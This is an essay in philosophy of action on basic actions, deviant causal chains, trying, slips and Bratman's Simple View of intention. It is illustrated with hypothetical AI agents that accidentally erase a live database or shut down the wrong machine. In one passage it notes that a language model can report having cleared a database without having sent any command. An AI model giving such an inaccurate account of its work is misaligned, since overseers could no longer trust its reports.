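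The case for counting a command as the agent's basic action is that issuing commands is what the agent knows how to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several senses of "basic" and gives the example of a baseball pitcher who may be unable to move her hands in the right way unless she is throwing a ball. She throws by moving her hands, but her throw is basic in the sense that she knows of no simpler action by which to do it. An agent's command might be basic in the same sense, even though the agent issues it by writing text.

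Davidson considered a similar objection about tying shoelaces. Most of us can't say how our fingers move when we do it, so it may seem that the basic action must include the laces. He replied that we can describe the movements as moving our fingers in just the way required to tie our laces. Similarly, an agent's basic action could still be producing text, described as producing just the text required to send a certain command.

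Whether an AI agent's basic action is producing text or issuing a command also depends on what we count as the agent. Chai and Railton use the word for a system with an internal architecture that is capable of agency. If the model alone is the agent, its basic action is producing text, and the software that passes on the command is part of the outside world. If the agent also includes that software, passing on the command is more like a signal travelling down a nerve. An AI agent is usually a model with tools, which is some reason to treat issuing the command as the basic action.

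Changing the database is harder to defend as a basic action. On Alvarez and Hyman's definition, an action is basic if its result is not an effect of the result of another action by the same agent. But the database empties because the command went out. If somebody had switched off the server, the agent would still have sent the command, although the database would not have changed.

Each choice draws the line between the basic action and its consequences in a different place:

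| Basic action | The mix-up | The hidden link | The fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing text | The live erasure is a consequence of text naming the live database | The live erasure is a consequence of text naming the test database | The model has written nothing, so there is no basic action |
| Issuing a command | The live erasure is a consequence of a command to the live database | The live erasure is a consequence of a command to the test database | A command goes out, and we must ask whether the agent issued it |
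| Changing a database | The live erasure is the result of the basic action | The live erasure is a consequence of the test database's emptying | The live database changes, and we must ask whether the agent changed it |

None of this changes the verdict on the mix-up, because the agent meant to erase the database called crm-10, and an agent can intend something beyond its basic action, as the queen intended the king's death. In the fault case, the choice affects only why we say that the agent did not act. If the surrounding software is part of the agent, the stray command resembles a tic. Alvarez and Hyman point out that a person's eyelids may flutter without her fluttering them. In the hidden-link case, the loss of the live records is a consequence whichever of the three choices we make.

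Some philosophers doubt that there are any basic actions, in the sense of actions we don't do by means of other actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Michael Thompson about a man who intentionally pushes a stone from one place to another. He also intentionally pushes it halfway, and half of that distance, and so on without end, so there is always some smaller action by which he pushes it.

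A language model's text is harder to divide this way, because the model produces it in separate pieces, each usually a word or part of a word. We could still try to divide the time each piece takes. But even if Thompson is right, we can still tell the act from its consequence. The agent clears the test database by writing a command, and the live database empties because of that.

### The wild pigs

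The accordion effect applies however strange the route from an action to its effect, but the route matters more when we ask whether the agent brought about the effect intentionally. Davidson discusses an example from Daniel Bennett in which a man tries to kill someone by shooting him. He misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man's shot caused the death, so he killed his victim. Yet it seems wrong to say that he killed him intentionally, even though he wanted him dead. Philosophers call this kind of route a *deviant causal chain*.

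David Armstrong suggested that the route must correspond, at least roughly, to the agent's practical reasoning. As Davidson explains the suggestion, the man reasoned that pulling the trigger would fire the gun, and that a bullet would then fly out, enter the victim's body and kill him. The gun fired and the bullet flew out, but what happened next did not match his reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele and Paul Moser proposed a similar condition, that a non-basic action is intentional only if it roughly follows the agent's plan, and the man's plan did not include a stampede.

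It is hard to say how closely events must match the plan. If the match had to be exact, we would do very little intentionally, since most people who turn on a light have no idea how the wiring works. A man who aims at his victim's head and hits him in the heart has still killed him intentionally. But if the plan is only that the victim will die as a result of the shot, his death in the stampede fits the plan too.

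It may help to ask whether the means worked for the reason the agent chose it. The man chose to shoot because bullets kill people, and that had nothing to do with how his victim died. Davidson was unsure whether anyone could solve this problem about outside events, and he thought a similar problem about what happens inside the agent was insurmountable. For example, a climber's wish to drop his companion might unnerve him into letting go.

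Something like the stampede could happen to an AI agent. Suppose an engineer asks one to take a website offline. It sends a shutdown command to the wrong machine, which happens to control the cooling, and the web server overheats and switches itself off. The agent took the website offline, but not intentionally, because the overheating wasn't part of its plan. An engineer who checked only whether the site was down would record a success. AI agents often write out a plan before they act, so the engineer could compare the plan with what happened, provided the written plan was what guided the command.

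### The verdict on the hidden link

In the hidden link case, the agent emptied the test database as planned, and its action then erased the live database too. If the agent can do anything intentionally, it cleared the test database intentionally. It did not erase the live database intentionally, because its plan contained nothing about that database.

The agent did erase the live database, however. Clearing the test database caused the live records to disappear, so on Davidson's view clearing the test database and erasing the live one were a single action, which was intentional under the first description. On Alvarez and Hyman's view, the agent performed a second action, whose result was that the live database was emptied, and it doesn't matter that this action was unintentional.

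The agent and the link both erased the live database, just as the queen and the poison both killed the king. Like the poison, the link works without anyone's further help, because it repeats every deletion automatically. The case would be harder to decide if a second agent had noticed the deletion and chosen to copy it.

It may still be misleading to say that the agent erased the customers' records. Miller (1975), in *Intentions and Consequences*, argues that a description of an act by its consequences can be true but give the wrong impression. Saying simply that someone did a thing suggests that she did it intentionally, even if the words don't strictly imply it. The engineer would do better to tell her customers that the agent cleared a test database and that a forgotten link then erased their records.

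The agent erased the live records, but it has a good excuse. Like the man who flips a switch and causes an explosion he had no reason to expect, it could not have known what would follow, because nothing it had access to mentioned the link. If the notes had contained a warning and the agent had not read them, it would still have erased the live records, but its excuse would have been much weaker.

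## Trying as the mark of action

In the mix-up, the AI agent tried to clear the test database but failed. Brian O'Shaughnessy and Jennifer Hornsby held that every action is or contains a trying, even one as easy as lifting a finger.

O'Shaughnessy called trying "the mental pineal gland", after the organ in which Descartes thought the mind and the body interact. According to Ludwig's *Let me go and try*, O'Shaughnessy identified trying with willing and thought that an action such as raising an arm has a trying as one of its parts. Hornsby went further in *Actions* (1980). According to Felix's *Slips, Thoughts and Actions* (2015), she held that every action is a trying, which takes place inside the body and causes the movement that other people see. On this view, when a woman moves her hand, her trying to move it is the action, and the hand's moving is an effect. If she is suddenly paralysed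 and tries to move her hand, she does just what she does when she succeeds, but her hand does not move.

### The doubtful onlooker

We rarely say that people are trying to do easy things. Wittgenstein remarked that raising his arm did not normally involve trying to. O'Shaughnessy's answer was to imagine an onlooker who has reason to doubt that the person will succeed. Suppose that on a freezing morning a man goes out to unlock his car, and a neighbour wrongly thinks the lock has frozen. She doesn't know whether he will open the door, but she knows that he will at least try. He opens it at once. The argument then runs as follows:

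1. The neighbour speaks truly when she says that he is trying to open the door.
2. Her doubt is a fact about her and changes nothing in him.
3. So he would have been trying to open the door even if nobody had doubted that he could.
4. Anything that a person does intentionally could have a doubtful onlooker.
5. So whoever does something intentionally is trying to do it.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained why the conclusion sounds wrong. If I can see the door opening and say only that the man is trying to open it, my remark may be true, but it is misleading. I have said less than I know, so you will suppose that the door is stuck.

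Ludwig doubts the first step, because a person can blamelessly say something untrue. Suppose Ludwig decides one Saturday to lie in bed an extra half hour. A friend who believes he has a compulsion to be at work by eight says, in good faith, that he is trying to stay in bed. Ludwig finds it very strange to say that she knows this. He suggests that "try" may have two uses, one of which requires some doubt or difficulty, and he thinks nothing in the theory of action depends on which use is the ordinary one.

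Better evidence for the conclusion doesn't rely on anybody's mistake. Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, point out that you often know that if you tried to raise your arm, you would succeed without effort. You could not know this if trying always took effort. When people say "I could beat him without even trying", they seem to mean without trying hard. It also seems right that you wouldn't have made an ordinary movement if you hadn't tried to.

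Even so, the conclusion is weaker than the view that O'Shaughnessy and Hornsby held. It covers only what people do intentionally, so extending it to every action would require something like Davidson's claim that every action is intentional under some description. It also doesn't show that the man's trying is an event inside him, since his trying to open the door may have consisted only of turning the key. O'Shaughnessy and Hornsby argued for the inner event from cases in which someone tries to move but no movement follows.

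### Landry's patient

William James described a patient of a doctor named Landry who had lost all feeling of the position of his arm. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Metaphysics of Action*, a review of a book by David-Hillel Ruben, retells the case. The blindfolded patient was to raise his arm at a signal, but when it came, the doctor held the arm down without the patient knowing. When the blindfold came off, the patient was surprised to find that he had not raised his arm.

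It seems he must have tried to raise it, since that would explain why he thought it was up. O'Shaughnessy argued that something must have happened at that moment to make it true that he tried. Its cause was his decision to raise the arm at the signal, and its effects included messages travelling down his nerves. O'Shaughnessy concluded that the trying was an event, even though the arm did not rise. Since the patient seems to have done everything he would normally do, it is natural to think that the same event occurs when nobody holds the arm, and causes the arm to rise.

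A test for action based on trying has to require that the trying produced the movement. Suppose the doctor had lifted the arm at the signal instead of holding it down. The patient would have tried to raise his arm, and his arm would have gone up, but he would not have raised it.

Landry's patient may have been pushing against the doctor's hand, in which case his muscles were working and his trying was not purely internal. Ludwig describes a purer case, in which a man unknowingly receives a drug that blocks the nerve signals to his muscles. He decides to raise his arm, but nothing moves. In an everyday example, a man who has seen someone wiggle her ears tries to wiggle his own, and when he asks his friend whether they moved, the friend says they didn't.

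Philosophers call this *naked trying*. Thor Grünbaum, in *Trying and the Arguments from Total Failure* (2008), questions how well we understand the scenarios that philosophers use to support it. His doubt is reasonable for the drug, which few of us have experienced, but the man with the ears is much more familiar. *Trying and Mental Causation* opposes the idea that everyday trying reveals a hidden inner event behind each action. On this view, trying is simply acting in ordinary cases. For example, someone who tries to open a stuck window is visibly pushing at it.

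Davidson took a similar line about failed attempts. He wrote that trying to do one thing may be simply doing another. If a woman flicks a switch and the bulb is dead, her attempt to turn on the light was her flicking of the switch, which she did intentionally. His criterion therefore counts most failed attempts as actions. (Criminal law has its own, narrower notion of an attempt.)

Davidson's answer does not work for the man with the drug, who did not try to raise his arm by doing something else. Under Davidson's criterion the man did not act, except perhaps in deciding to raise it. Hornsby would say that he acted but his action had no effect. Davidson thought that nothing could prevent a basic action, so the idea of trying did not apply to it. Ludwig thinks this is plainly false, because people with injuries and illnesses often try to make simple movements and fail.

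An AI agent's failures are usually more like the dead bulb. If the agent sends a command to erase a database and the system denies permission, it has still sent the command. A case closer to paralysis would involve stopping the model from producing text. Software can prevent a model from writing certain words, so suppose it blocks "erase" when the model is about to write it. If the model tried to write the word, then its trying was somewhere in its computations.

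The surprise of Landry's patient was good evidence that he had tried. An AI agent's report that it has cleared a database is weaker evidence of trying, because a language model can write such a report without having sent any command. To find out whether the agent tried, an engineer should check the log for the command.

### Whether there are tryings at all

Ludwig thinks the search for an inner event rests on a mistake about the word "try". On his account, "she tried to open the door" is short for "she did something with the intention of opening the door". She may have turned the knob, pushed with her shoulder or looked for a key. These actions share only their aim. We do something when we try, but it doesn't follow that trying is the thing we do.

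He finds some support in grammar. We can talk about a man's violent opening of a door, or his repeated openings of it, but "his violent trying to open the door" and "his tryings to open the door" are not good English. This suggests that "trying to open the door" does not pick out an event the way "opening of the door" does, although grammar alone can hardly settle what exists.

The man with the drug is the hard case for this account, because he seems to have done nothing with the intention of raising his arm. Ludwig replies that "do" covers more than actions, since snoring and falling down are also things you can be doing. The man intended to raise his arm at a certain moment, and when he saw that the moment had come, his intention began to take effect. This was something he did in the loose sense, which is enough for him to have tried, but it was not an action.

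Ludwig counts only steps that belong to the action itself, as the person intends it. Someone who buys paint intending to paint her house is therefore not yet trying to paint it. He also considers a man who once saw a door open just after somebody flapped his arms, and now flaps his own arms in front of a door. The man will say that he is trying to open it, but we may not agree. Similarly, it is odd to say that Jack tried to start a car when there was no car to start, though he could certainly have tried to find the Fountain of Youth, which does not exist either. Ludwig leaves open whether trying requires some objective link between what a person does and the aim. If it does, an AI agent that sends an erase command for a database that was removed last year may not have tried to erase it.

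If Ludwig is right, we cannot explain what action is by trying instead of intention, because to say that someone tried is already to mention an intention. We could not even say that everyone who tries acts, since the man with the drug tried without acting.

Ruben also denies that there are events of trying, although he accepts that Landry's patient tried and that we try whenever we act. On his account, a person tries to do something if she would have done it intentionally with enough skill and nothing preventing her. Landry's patient counts as having tried to raise his arm because he would have raised it if the doctor had not held it down.

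Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this gets the explanation backwards. If the patient would have raised his arm had the doctor not been in the way, that must be because he had already done his part, and his doing so looks like the event Ruben wants to avoid. The objection is strong but not conclusive. Something must have made it true that the patient would have raised his arm, but it might have been activity in his brain that was not itself a trying.

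Ruben's account would also make it circular to define intentional action in terms of trying, because it defines trying in terms of what someone would have done intentionally. But it suggests an experiment that engineers could run on an AI agent, though not on a patient. They could restore the agent and its surroundings to an earlier state, remove the obstacle and see what the agent does. They might have to repeat this many times, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the agent erased the database in seven runs out of ten, it would still be unclear whether it had been trying to do so originally.

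### Trying to try

Holguín and Lederman argue that trying has an unusual property, which they call being *agentially perfect*. A doing is agentially perfect if, necessarily, an agent does it if and only if the agent tries to do it. They take no side on whether there are events of trying.

We can try to do most things and fail, or do them without trying. A tired parent may try to stay calm and still fly into a rage. Anyone who tries to think about Confucius may succeed, since you can hardly try without having him in mind, but he may also come to mind when you aren't trying. Perhaps nobody defrauds the state without trying to, but people do try and fail.

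If we write T(φ) for trying to do φ, the claim that trying is agentially perfect comes to this:

Necessarily, T(T(φ)) if and only if T(φ).

In other words, anyone who tries to try to do something tries to do it, and anyone who tries to do something tries to try to do it. Holguín and Lederman give the example of asking people to lift a rock with their minds. Most people stare at the rock, scrunch up their faces and imagine it rising. If someone said he had not tried to lift it but had tried to try, it would be hard to imagine what could have gone wrong between trying to try and trying, or how scrunching up his face differently would have helped. For the other direction, suppose a friend advises you to try to try something impossible. You could follow her advice just by trying something impossible.

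McGinn, in *Trying*, denies that anyone can try to try to open a letter. Holguín and Lederman think that trying to try is the same thing as trying. They may disagree with McGinn less than it seems, because they also don't believe that a further attempt comes before the ordinary one.

The case of a yoga student is harder for Holguín and Lederman. His teacher tells the class not to try to breathe from the diaphragm, but to let it happen naturally, and he can't help trying. He seems to be trying to breathe from the diaphragm without trying to try, since he is trying *not* to try. Holguín and Lederman reply that a person can try to do something while also trying not to do it. For example, a darts player may have learned that she hits the bullseye most often when she tries to miss it by aiming a foot too high. The comparison isn't very close, though, because she aims high in order to hit the bullseye,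 and the student has no similar reason for trying to try.

If Holguín and Lederman are right, there is a good argument that every basic action is a trying:

1. Whatever someone does intentionally, she does by trying to do it.
2. A basic action is something that she does intentionally, but not by doing anything else.
3. So in a basic action, trying to do it cannot be something else that she does. Doing it and trying to do it must be the same.

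The first premise needs an exception for side effects. A marathon runner may know that the race will ruin her shoes and, on one view, ruin them intentionally, although she isn't trying to. A regress also threatens if trying is itself intentional, because to try she would have to try to try, and to do that she would have to try to try to try, and so on. She could never begin if these were all different things, but the problem goes away if trying to try is just trying.

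Intentional action would then begin with trying. Trying would still not define action, and Holguín and Lederman suspect that neither can be analysed in terms of the other. They also deny that trying to do something requires intending to succeed. Michael Bratman's example of two linked video games is central to that dispute.

The idea that basic actions are tryings has the advantage of covering agents without bodies. McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, argues that a mind without a body could try to do things, and could act if it had a suitable causal link to the world. If so, an AI agent's lack of a body is no reason to deny that it acts. But we still have to decide which event counts as its trying. On Hornsby's view, it would be the computations that come before the text. On the view that ordinary trying is nothing hidden, the agent's attempt to erase a database is just its sending the command.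 This second view is easier to reconcile with the reasons for treating commands as the agent's basic actions.

### Slips

A man driving home from work turns by habit towards the house he moved out of last month. He knows where he lives, he is a good driver, and nobody made him turn. In *The Argument from Slips*, Amaya defines a slip as an action contrary to a governing intention. Unlike a tic, a slip is usually easy to correct once the person notices it.

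Slips also differ from mistakes that come from false beliefs. Felix describes a professor who knocked on his own office door because he thought it was his neighbour's. Another professor, late for lunch, marched straight past the restaurant he meant to enter, though he had no false belief about where its door was. Davidson's criterion easily covers the professor at his office, who intentionally knocked on the door in front of him. It is less clear whether it covers the one who passed the restaurant.

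Katarzyna Paprzycka, writing under the name Kay Peabody, argued in 2005 that Davidson's criterion cannot count slips as actions. Felix explains her argument with an example in which a woman steps into a lift to go to the third floor. She knows which button to press, but she presses 7. If pressing 7 was her action, Davidson's criterion requires it to have been intentional under some description, but such a description is hard to find.

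If she took the 7 for a 3, she made a mistake of belief, not a slip. We could say instead that she intentionally pressed *a* button, but Peabody replied that intending something specific does not involve intending something more general. If it did, a man who intends to eat a steak would also intend to do something, and his mouth watering would fulfil that intention and count as an action. Ludwig makes a similar point about someone who means to paint a room blue and by mistake paints it red. She has painted it some colour, but she has not carried out any intention she acted with.

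Davidson could also say that the woman intentionally stretched out her finger. Felix objects that stretching her finger is not what she saw as worth doing. That seems beside the point, because the criterion requires only that what she did be intentional under some true description, even an uninteresting one. So Davidson has a reasonable answer about the lift. He would have more trouble with William James's absent-minded people, who go to their bedrooms to change for dinner, take off one garment after another and end up in bed, which is not part of changing for dinner.

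In another of Ludwig's difficult cases, you cross your hands and interlace your fingers, and someone points to one of them. You try to move that finger, but may find that you have moved the matching finger of the other hand. You seem to have done something, but apparently not intentionally under any description.

Trying is useful here because we can try to do things that we never do. The woman in the lift did not press 3, but she was trying to. On Hornsby's view, this trying was her action. It caused her finger to press 7, so she pressed 7. Amaya also thinks that slips and successful actions both involve a competent attempt. The driver turned towards his old house only because he had set out for home and still intended to get there.

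Peabody thought that this explains in what sense the woman was trying to press 3, but not in what sense she was trying to press 7. In Peabody's example, Kerstin asks Martin for water. Martin wants orange juice himself, and he absent-mindedly pours juice into both glasses. In one sense he was trying to give her water, since that was his intention. But if Kerstin had stopped him just before he poured, we could also have said that he was trying to pour her juice. Peabody held that the pouring was Martin's action because he was trying to pour juice in this second, more outward sense, whatever he intended.

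She used Davidson's unnerved climber to separate the two senses. He intended to let go of his companion's rope, but it slid from his hands before he had started to act on that intention. If someone said he had been trying to let go, he could truthfully deny it.

Felix agrees that slips are actions but thinks Peabody went too far in separating them from the mind. An action is a slip only because it departs from what the person intended, and without reference to the mind it is hard to distinguish Martin's pouring from a spasm. Also, if "he was trying to pour juice" means only that he was pouring it himself, it restates what we wanted to explain. Hornsby's original view doesn't need this second sense of "trying", since it is enough that Martin was trying to pour water and that his attempt resulted in his pouring juice.

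Davidson could borrow this solution. He thought that an attempt consists of something the person does, so "trying to press 3" should describe what the woman did in the lift. Her trying was surely intentional. Holguín and Lederman argue that nobody tries unintentionally, just as nobody chooses unintentionally. If Davidson accepted "trying to press 3" as a description of her movement, his criterion would count the slip as an action after all. Neither approach helps much with the woman who winds her hair round her finger without noticing, because she was probably not trying to do anything.

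### The verdicts on the mix-up and the fault

Holguín and Lederman mention a thrillseeker who poisons himself by trying to get high, because the dealer sold him poison. He wasn't trying to poison himself. The database mix-up is similar. If an AI agent can try to do anything, it was trying to clear the test database, and its attempt emptied the live one. It therefore erased the live database without trying to.

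Davidson's criterion led to the same conclusion because the agent erased crm-10 intentionally, wrongly believing it to be the test copy. That explanation does not apply to a slip. Suppose the agent correctly identifies crm-01 as the test copy in its reasoning, but then writes "crm-10" in the command. It has no false belief about crm-10 and does not mean to erase anything by that name. The erasure is still its action, because it is trying to clear crm-01 and the command it writes to do so erases crm-10.

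These two versions may be hard to tell apart. If the agent wrote the correct name in its reasoning just before writing the wrong one in the command, that is some evidence of a slip, provided the reasoning was guiding the command. The difference matters for repairs, because clearer database labels might prevent a false belief but do little about a slip.

In the fault, a bug sends an erase command before the model has written anything. The agent has not begun trying to do anything, so no attempt of its own leads to the erasure. Ruben's account gives the same result, because no obstacle prevents the agent from doing something it was about to do. The erasure is therefore not its action. The onlooker argument alone would not establish this, because it shows only that *intentional* actions require trying. But the model has not produced anything, so we have no reason to suspect that the erasure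 is an unintentional action either.

The agent did not try to erase the live database, though an engineer who saw only the log might reasonably say it had, since the command went out under its name. She would be wrong in the same way as the friend who thought that Ludwig was struggling to stay in bed. She would still be wrong if the agent had already been working on the test database when the bug struck. It would have been trying to do something, but its trying would not have caused the loss.

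## Trying to do something without intending it

*Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman 1984) rejects the *Simple View*, which holds that anyone who does something intentionally must have intended to do it. Bratman thought that common sense leans towards this view. A woman who starts her car intentionally surely intends to do something, and it is natural to think she intends to start the car.

In the double repair, the AI agent requested both a reset of the test server and the erasure of the live database, knowing that the system would carry out only one. The system processed the erasure first. If the Simple View is true and the agent erased the live database intentionally, then it intended to erase it. Since it treated the two requests alike, it presumably intended the reset as well, although it knew that only one could happen.

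### Intentions as parts of plans

Bratman's argument rests on the idea that the purpose of intentions is to settle in advance what people will do, so that they can fit other plans around it. A man who intends to drive to the airport at six can book a parking space and turn down a friend's offer of a lift at eight. He could not plan this way around everything he merely wants.

Intentions therefore have to fit together in a way that desires do not. You can rationally want to play basketball this afternoon and also want to finish a paper, knowing there isn't time for both, but it would be irrational to intend to do both. Bratman calls a person's intentions *strongly consistent*, relative to her beliefs, if she could combine them all into one plan that could succeed in a world where her beliefs are true. He holds that, other things being equal, rational people keep their intentions strongly consistent.

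### The three video games

A man is playing a video game in which he has to guide a missile into a target. He is good at such games, but this one is hard and he doubts he will succeed. He hits the target in just the way he was trying to. It seems clear that he hit it intentionally, so according to the Simple View he intended to hit it. Bratman doesn't object to this so far, because you can intend to do something while doubting that you will.

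Now suppose the man is ambidextrous and plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He still hit target 1 intentionally, so the Simple View implies that he intended to. But he was trying just as hard to hit target 2, with the same skill and the same doubts, so he must have intended to hit that one too. That conclusion is also acceptable, since it was possible to hit both.

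Finally, suppose the two games are linked, and he knows it. Hitting either target earns a reward, but he cannot hit both. If he is about to hit both at once, the machines shut down. He decides to play both games anyway, and again he hits target 1.

Some numbers show that his decision is sensible. Say that he has a 0.3 chance of hitting each target, that the two chances are independent, and that he wins nothing if he would have hit both:

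- He hits exactly one target with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.
- He would have hit both, and the machines shut down, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.
- He misses both with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

He has a 0.42 chance of winning if he plays both games, and a 0.3 chance if he plays one. Playing both would still be better if dividing his attention cut his chance at each target to 0.19. In general, if his chance at each target is *p*, playing both is better when 2*p*(1 − *p*) is greater than *p*, which is true when *p* is between zero and one half. An expert who hits eight targets out of ten would do better playing only one game, because playing both would cut her chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.32.

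The argument against the Simple View is then as follows:

1. The man hits target 1 intentionally.
2. If the Simple View is true, he intended to hit target 1.
3. His attitude to target 2 was the same, so he intended to hit target 2 as well.
4. He knew that he could not hit both, so it would have been irrational to intend to hit each.
5. But he was not being irrational.
6. So the Simple View is false.

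### The carbon copies

Davidson's man with the carbon paper provides a shorter argument. He may make ten copies intentionally while doubting that he is succeeding. Some philosophers, including Paul Grice and Gilbert Harman, have held that a person intends to do something only if she believes she will do it. This would explain why "I intend to go to the concert, but I may not go" sounds odd. If they are right, the man makes ten copies intentionally without intending to make ten.

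Bratman did not want to rely on this argument, because he doubted that intending to do something requires believing that you will do it. He might plan to stop at a bookshop on his way home while knowing that, once he is on his bicycle, he tends to go into "automatic pilot" and forget. He still plans to stop, even though he doesn't believe that he will. A defender of the Simple View can therefore say that the man with the carbon paper does intend to make ten copies and merely doubts that he will. That reply doesn't help with the linked games, because there the man knows he can't hit both targets.

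### Whether he hit target 1 intentionally

A defender of the Simple View might say that the man intentionally hit one of the two targets, which he could consistently intend to do, but that strictly speaking he did not intentionally hit *target 1*.

Bratman agrees that this is the right description of some similar cases. Suppose you have one gun and two targets close together, and are only good enough to aim at the pair. If you hit target 1, it is plausible that you intentionally hit one of the targets but did not intentionally hit target 1. The man playing the linked games is in a different position. He watches target 1 and corrects the missile's course by what he sees of that target, and he stops because he sees that he has hit it. (If the machine had told him only that he had hit one of the two, Bratman allows that the defender might have a point.)

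Peet's *Contrastive Intentions* takes an example from Ben Bronner and Simon Goldstein in which the role of steering is less clear. Millie posts a bomb to the Smiths' house, intending to kill either Mr Smith or Ms Smith. Mr Smith opens the parcel and dies. Millie seems to have killed him intentionally, although she did not aim at him any more than the person with one gun aimed at target 1. Perhaps we judge the two cases differently because a man's death matters more than a hole in a target.

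### Whether he was trying for each target

Ludwig holds that to try to do a thing is to do something with the intention of doing that thing, so he cannot accept that the man tried to hit each target without intending to hit each. He replies that steering a missile towards a target is not the same as trying to hit it. If the rules were reversed, so that the player won only by hitting both targets and lost by hitting just one, the player would still steer each missile separately. But Ludwig thinks the player would be trying only to hit both targets together, not to hit each one, because hitting just one would not be even a partial success.

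This is not obvious. A student who will lose her place unless she passes two exams is surely trying to pass each of them. If she passes chemistry and fails physics, she has succeeded at something she was trying to do, even though passing chemistry did her no good.

Ludwig also argues that trying must meet the same demand for consistency as intending, since both aim at changing the world to fit what the person has in mind. If it is irrational to intend two things that you know exclude each other, it should be just as irrational to try for both. But the man's policy raises his chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.42, so it is hard to see what is irrational about it, and "trying for both" is the natural description of it. Ludwig has to say that the man is trying for only one thing, to hit one target or the other.

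Some other cases seem to involve trying without intending. If a rich friend offers you a million euros to attempt a five-minute mile, and will pay even if you fail, you have an excellent reason to try but apparently no reason to run that fast, and so no reason to intend to. Or you might try to lift a boulder to prove to a friend that you can't. Ludwig answers that if trying requires intending, a reason to try is also a reason to intend. You can therefore rationally intend to lift the boulder, as long as intending to lift it serves some purpose besides lifting it. This answer is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already think that trying requires intending.

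### Whether he could reasonably intend both

A defender of the Simple View could also accept that the man intended to hit each target but deny that this was irrational. They could argue that the demand for consistency is only a presumption, and that the reward was a good enough reason to override it. Bratman replies that the man had no need to override it. To have the best chance of the reward, he had to *try* to hit each target, and he could do that without intending to hit each one.

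Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, describes a weaker demand that the man would meet. If you intend one thing, you should not intend another when you believe that *intending* the second would prevent the first. The man believes that hitting target 1 would prevent him from hitting target 2, but he doesn't believe that intending to hit target 1 would, because he is far from sure that he can hit it. If target 1 were so easy that he was bound to hit it once he decided to, deciding to hit it would prevent him from hitting target 2, and intending both would be irrational.

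Núñez does not claim that this is the only consistency that rationality requires. If it were, the argument from the linked games would fail at its fourth step, but intentions would also be much less useful for planning. A man who intends to hit target 1 and intends to hit target 2 cannot plan the rest of his day around hitting either one.

Bratman's view also faces an objection from Hugh McCann, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it multiplies states very like intentions. We would ordinarily say that the man steers his missile with the intention of hitting target 1. On Bratman's view he does not intend to hit it, so the phrase "with the intention of" has to be ambiguous. Some philosophers suggest instead that he partly intends to hit each target, just as someone can partly believe that it will rain.

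Peet proposes that we always intend one thing *rather than* another. The man intends to hit target 1 rather than neither target, and target 2 rather than neither, but he does not intend to hit target 1 rather than target 2. These intentions are consistent, and they satisfy a version of the Simple View on which doing something intentionally requires intending it rather than some alternative.

Peet denies that the man therefore intends to hit both targets rather than neither. If you intend to go to the gym rather than a party, and to the library rather than the party, we would normally conclude that you are going to both. But Peet argues that this conclusion is reasonable only because gyms and libraries serve different purposes. If you go out in your best suit with an umbrella and an ugly coat, you may intend to use the umbrella rather than get wet, and to wear the coat rather than get wet.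 You don't intend to use both, since once the umbrella works you have no use for the coat.

Peet's proposal is ingenious, but he concedes a good deal to Bratman. He admits that the Simple View is strictly false if "intention" means only a full commitment to doing something. He and Bratman agree that the man hits target 1 intentionally without being fully committed to hitting it, and they disagree mainly about what else to call an intention.

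### Motivational potential

If the man did not intend to hit target 1, he must have intended something else. Bratman suggests that he may have intended to try for each target, to hit each if he could, or to hit one of the two. He could hit target 1 intentionally while carrying out any of these intentions, so Bratman says that hitting it is within the intention's *motivational potential*. This potential includes everything the person could do intentionally while carrying out the intention, given what she wants and believes.

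The phrase does not explain why an action is intentional, and Bratman did not mean it to. He called it a placeholder, for a theory to replace with actual conditions. He gave a rough example of what these might look like. A person does A intentionally if:

1. she wants to do A, and for that reason intends to try to do it;
2. she does A in the course of carrying out that intention;
3. she does A in the way she was trying to;
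4. her doing so depends, in an appropriate way, on her skills.

Anscombe remarked that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", and one might say the same of intending. If the man does everything he can to hit target 1, it is unclear what more intending to hit it would require. Bratman answers that the difference shows in the rest of the man's plans. If he intended to hit target 1, he would rule out anything he knew to be incompatible with hitting it, including hitting target 2. He doesn't rule that out, since he is also aiming at target 2 with his other hand.

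People can also bring about a side effect intentionally without intending it. A marathon runner who knows that the race will wear down her shoes doesn't intend to wear them down, because she doesn't think about how to do it or check during the race that it's happening. But if the shoes are a family heirloom and she thinks about the damage as she runs, Bratman thinks we would say she wore them down intentionally, even though she still intends only to run the race.

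Bratman explains this by how we use the two words. We use "intentionally" partly to pick out what we may hold people responsible for, and people are still responsible for a bad effect they foresaw even if they didn't want it. But we use "intend" to explain and predict what people will do. If we said that the runner intended to ruin her shoes, we would expect her to look for a rougher road when the first one proved too smooth. Bratman thinks an advantage of his view is that concern with responsibility can affect which acts we call intentional without distorting our account of what is in people's minds.

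### The chairman and the environment

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, tested how people use the word "intentionally". He gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan public park one of two stories, chosen at random. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. The other story is identical except that the programme helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care at all about helping it.

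Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 77% of those who read about the help said he did *not* help it intentionally. Yet he foresaw the side effect in both stories and was equally indifferent to it.

Knobe repeated the experiment on 42 people with a story about a lieutenant who sends his men up a hill and cares only about capturing it. When the order moved soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally. When it moved soldiers out of the line of fire, 70% said he did not do this intentionally. Across both experiments, participants gave an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and 1.4 for praise, and those who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the side effect intentional.

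These results alone do not refute the Simple View, because Knobe did not ask whether the chairman *intended* to harm the environment. If people thought he did, their answers would fit the Simple View. But *On trying to save the simple view* (Nadelhoffer, 2006) points to growing evidence that, in cases that raise moral questions, people are much more willing to say that someone did something intentionally than that he intended to do it. The Simple View does not allow for someone doing a thing intentionally without intending to do it.

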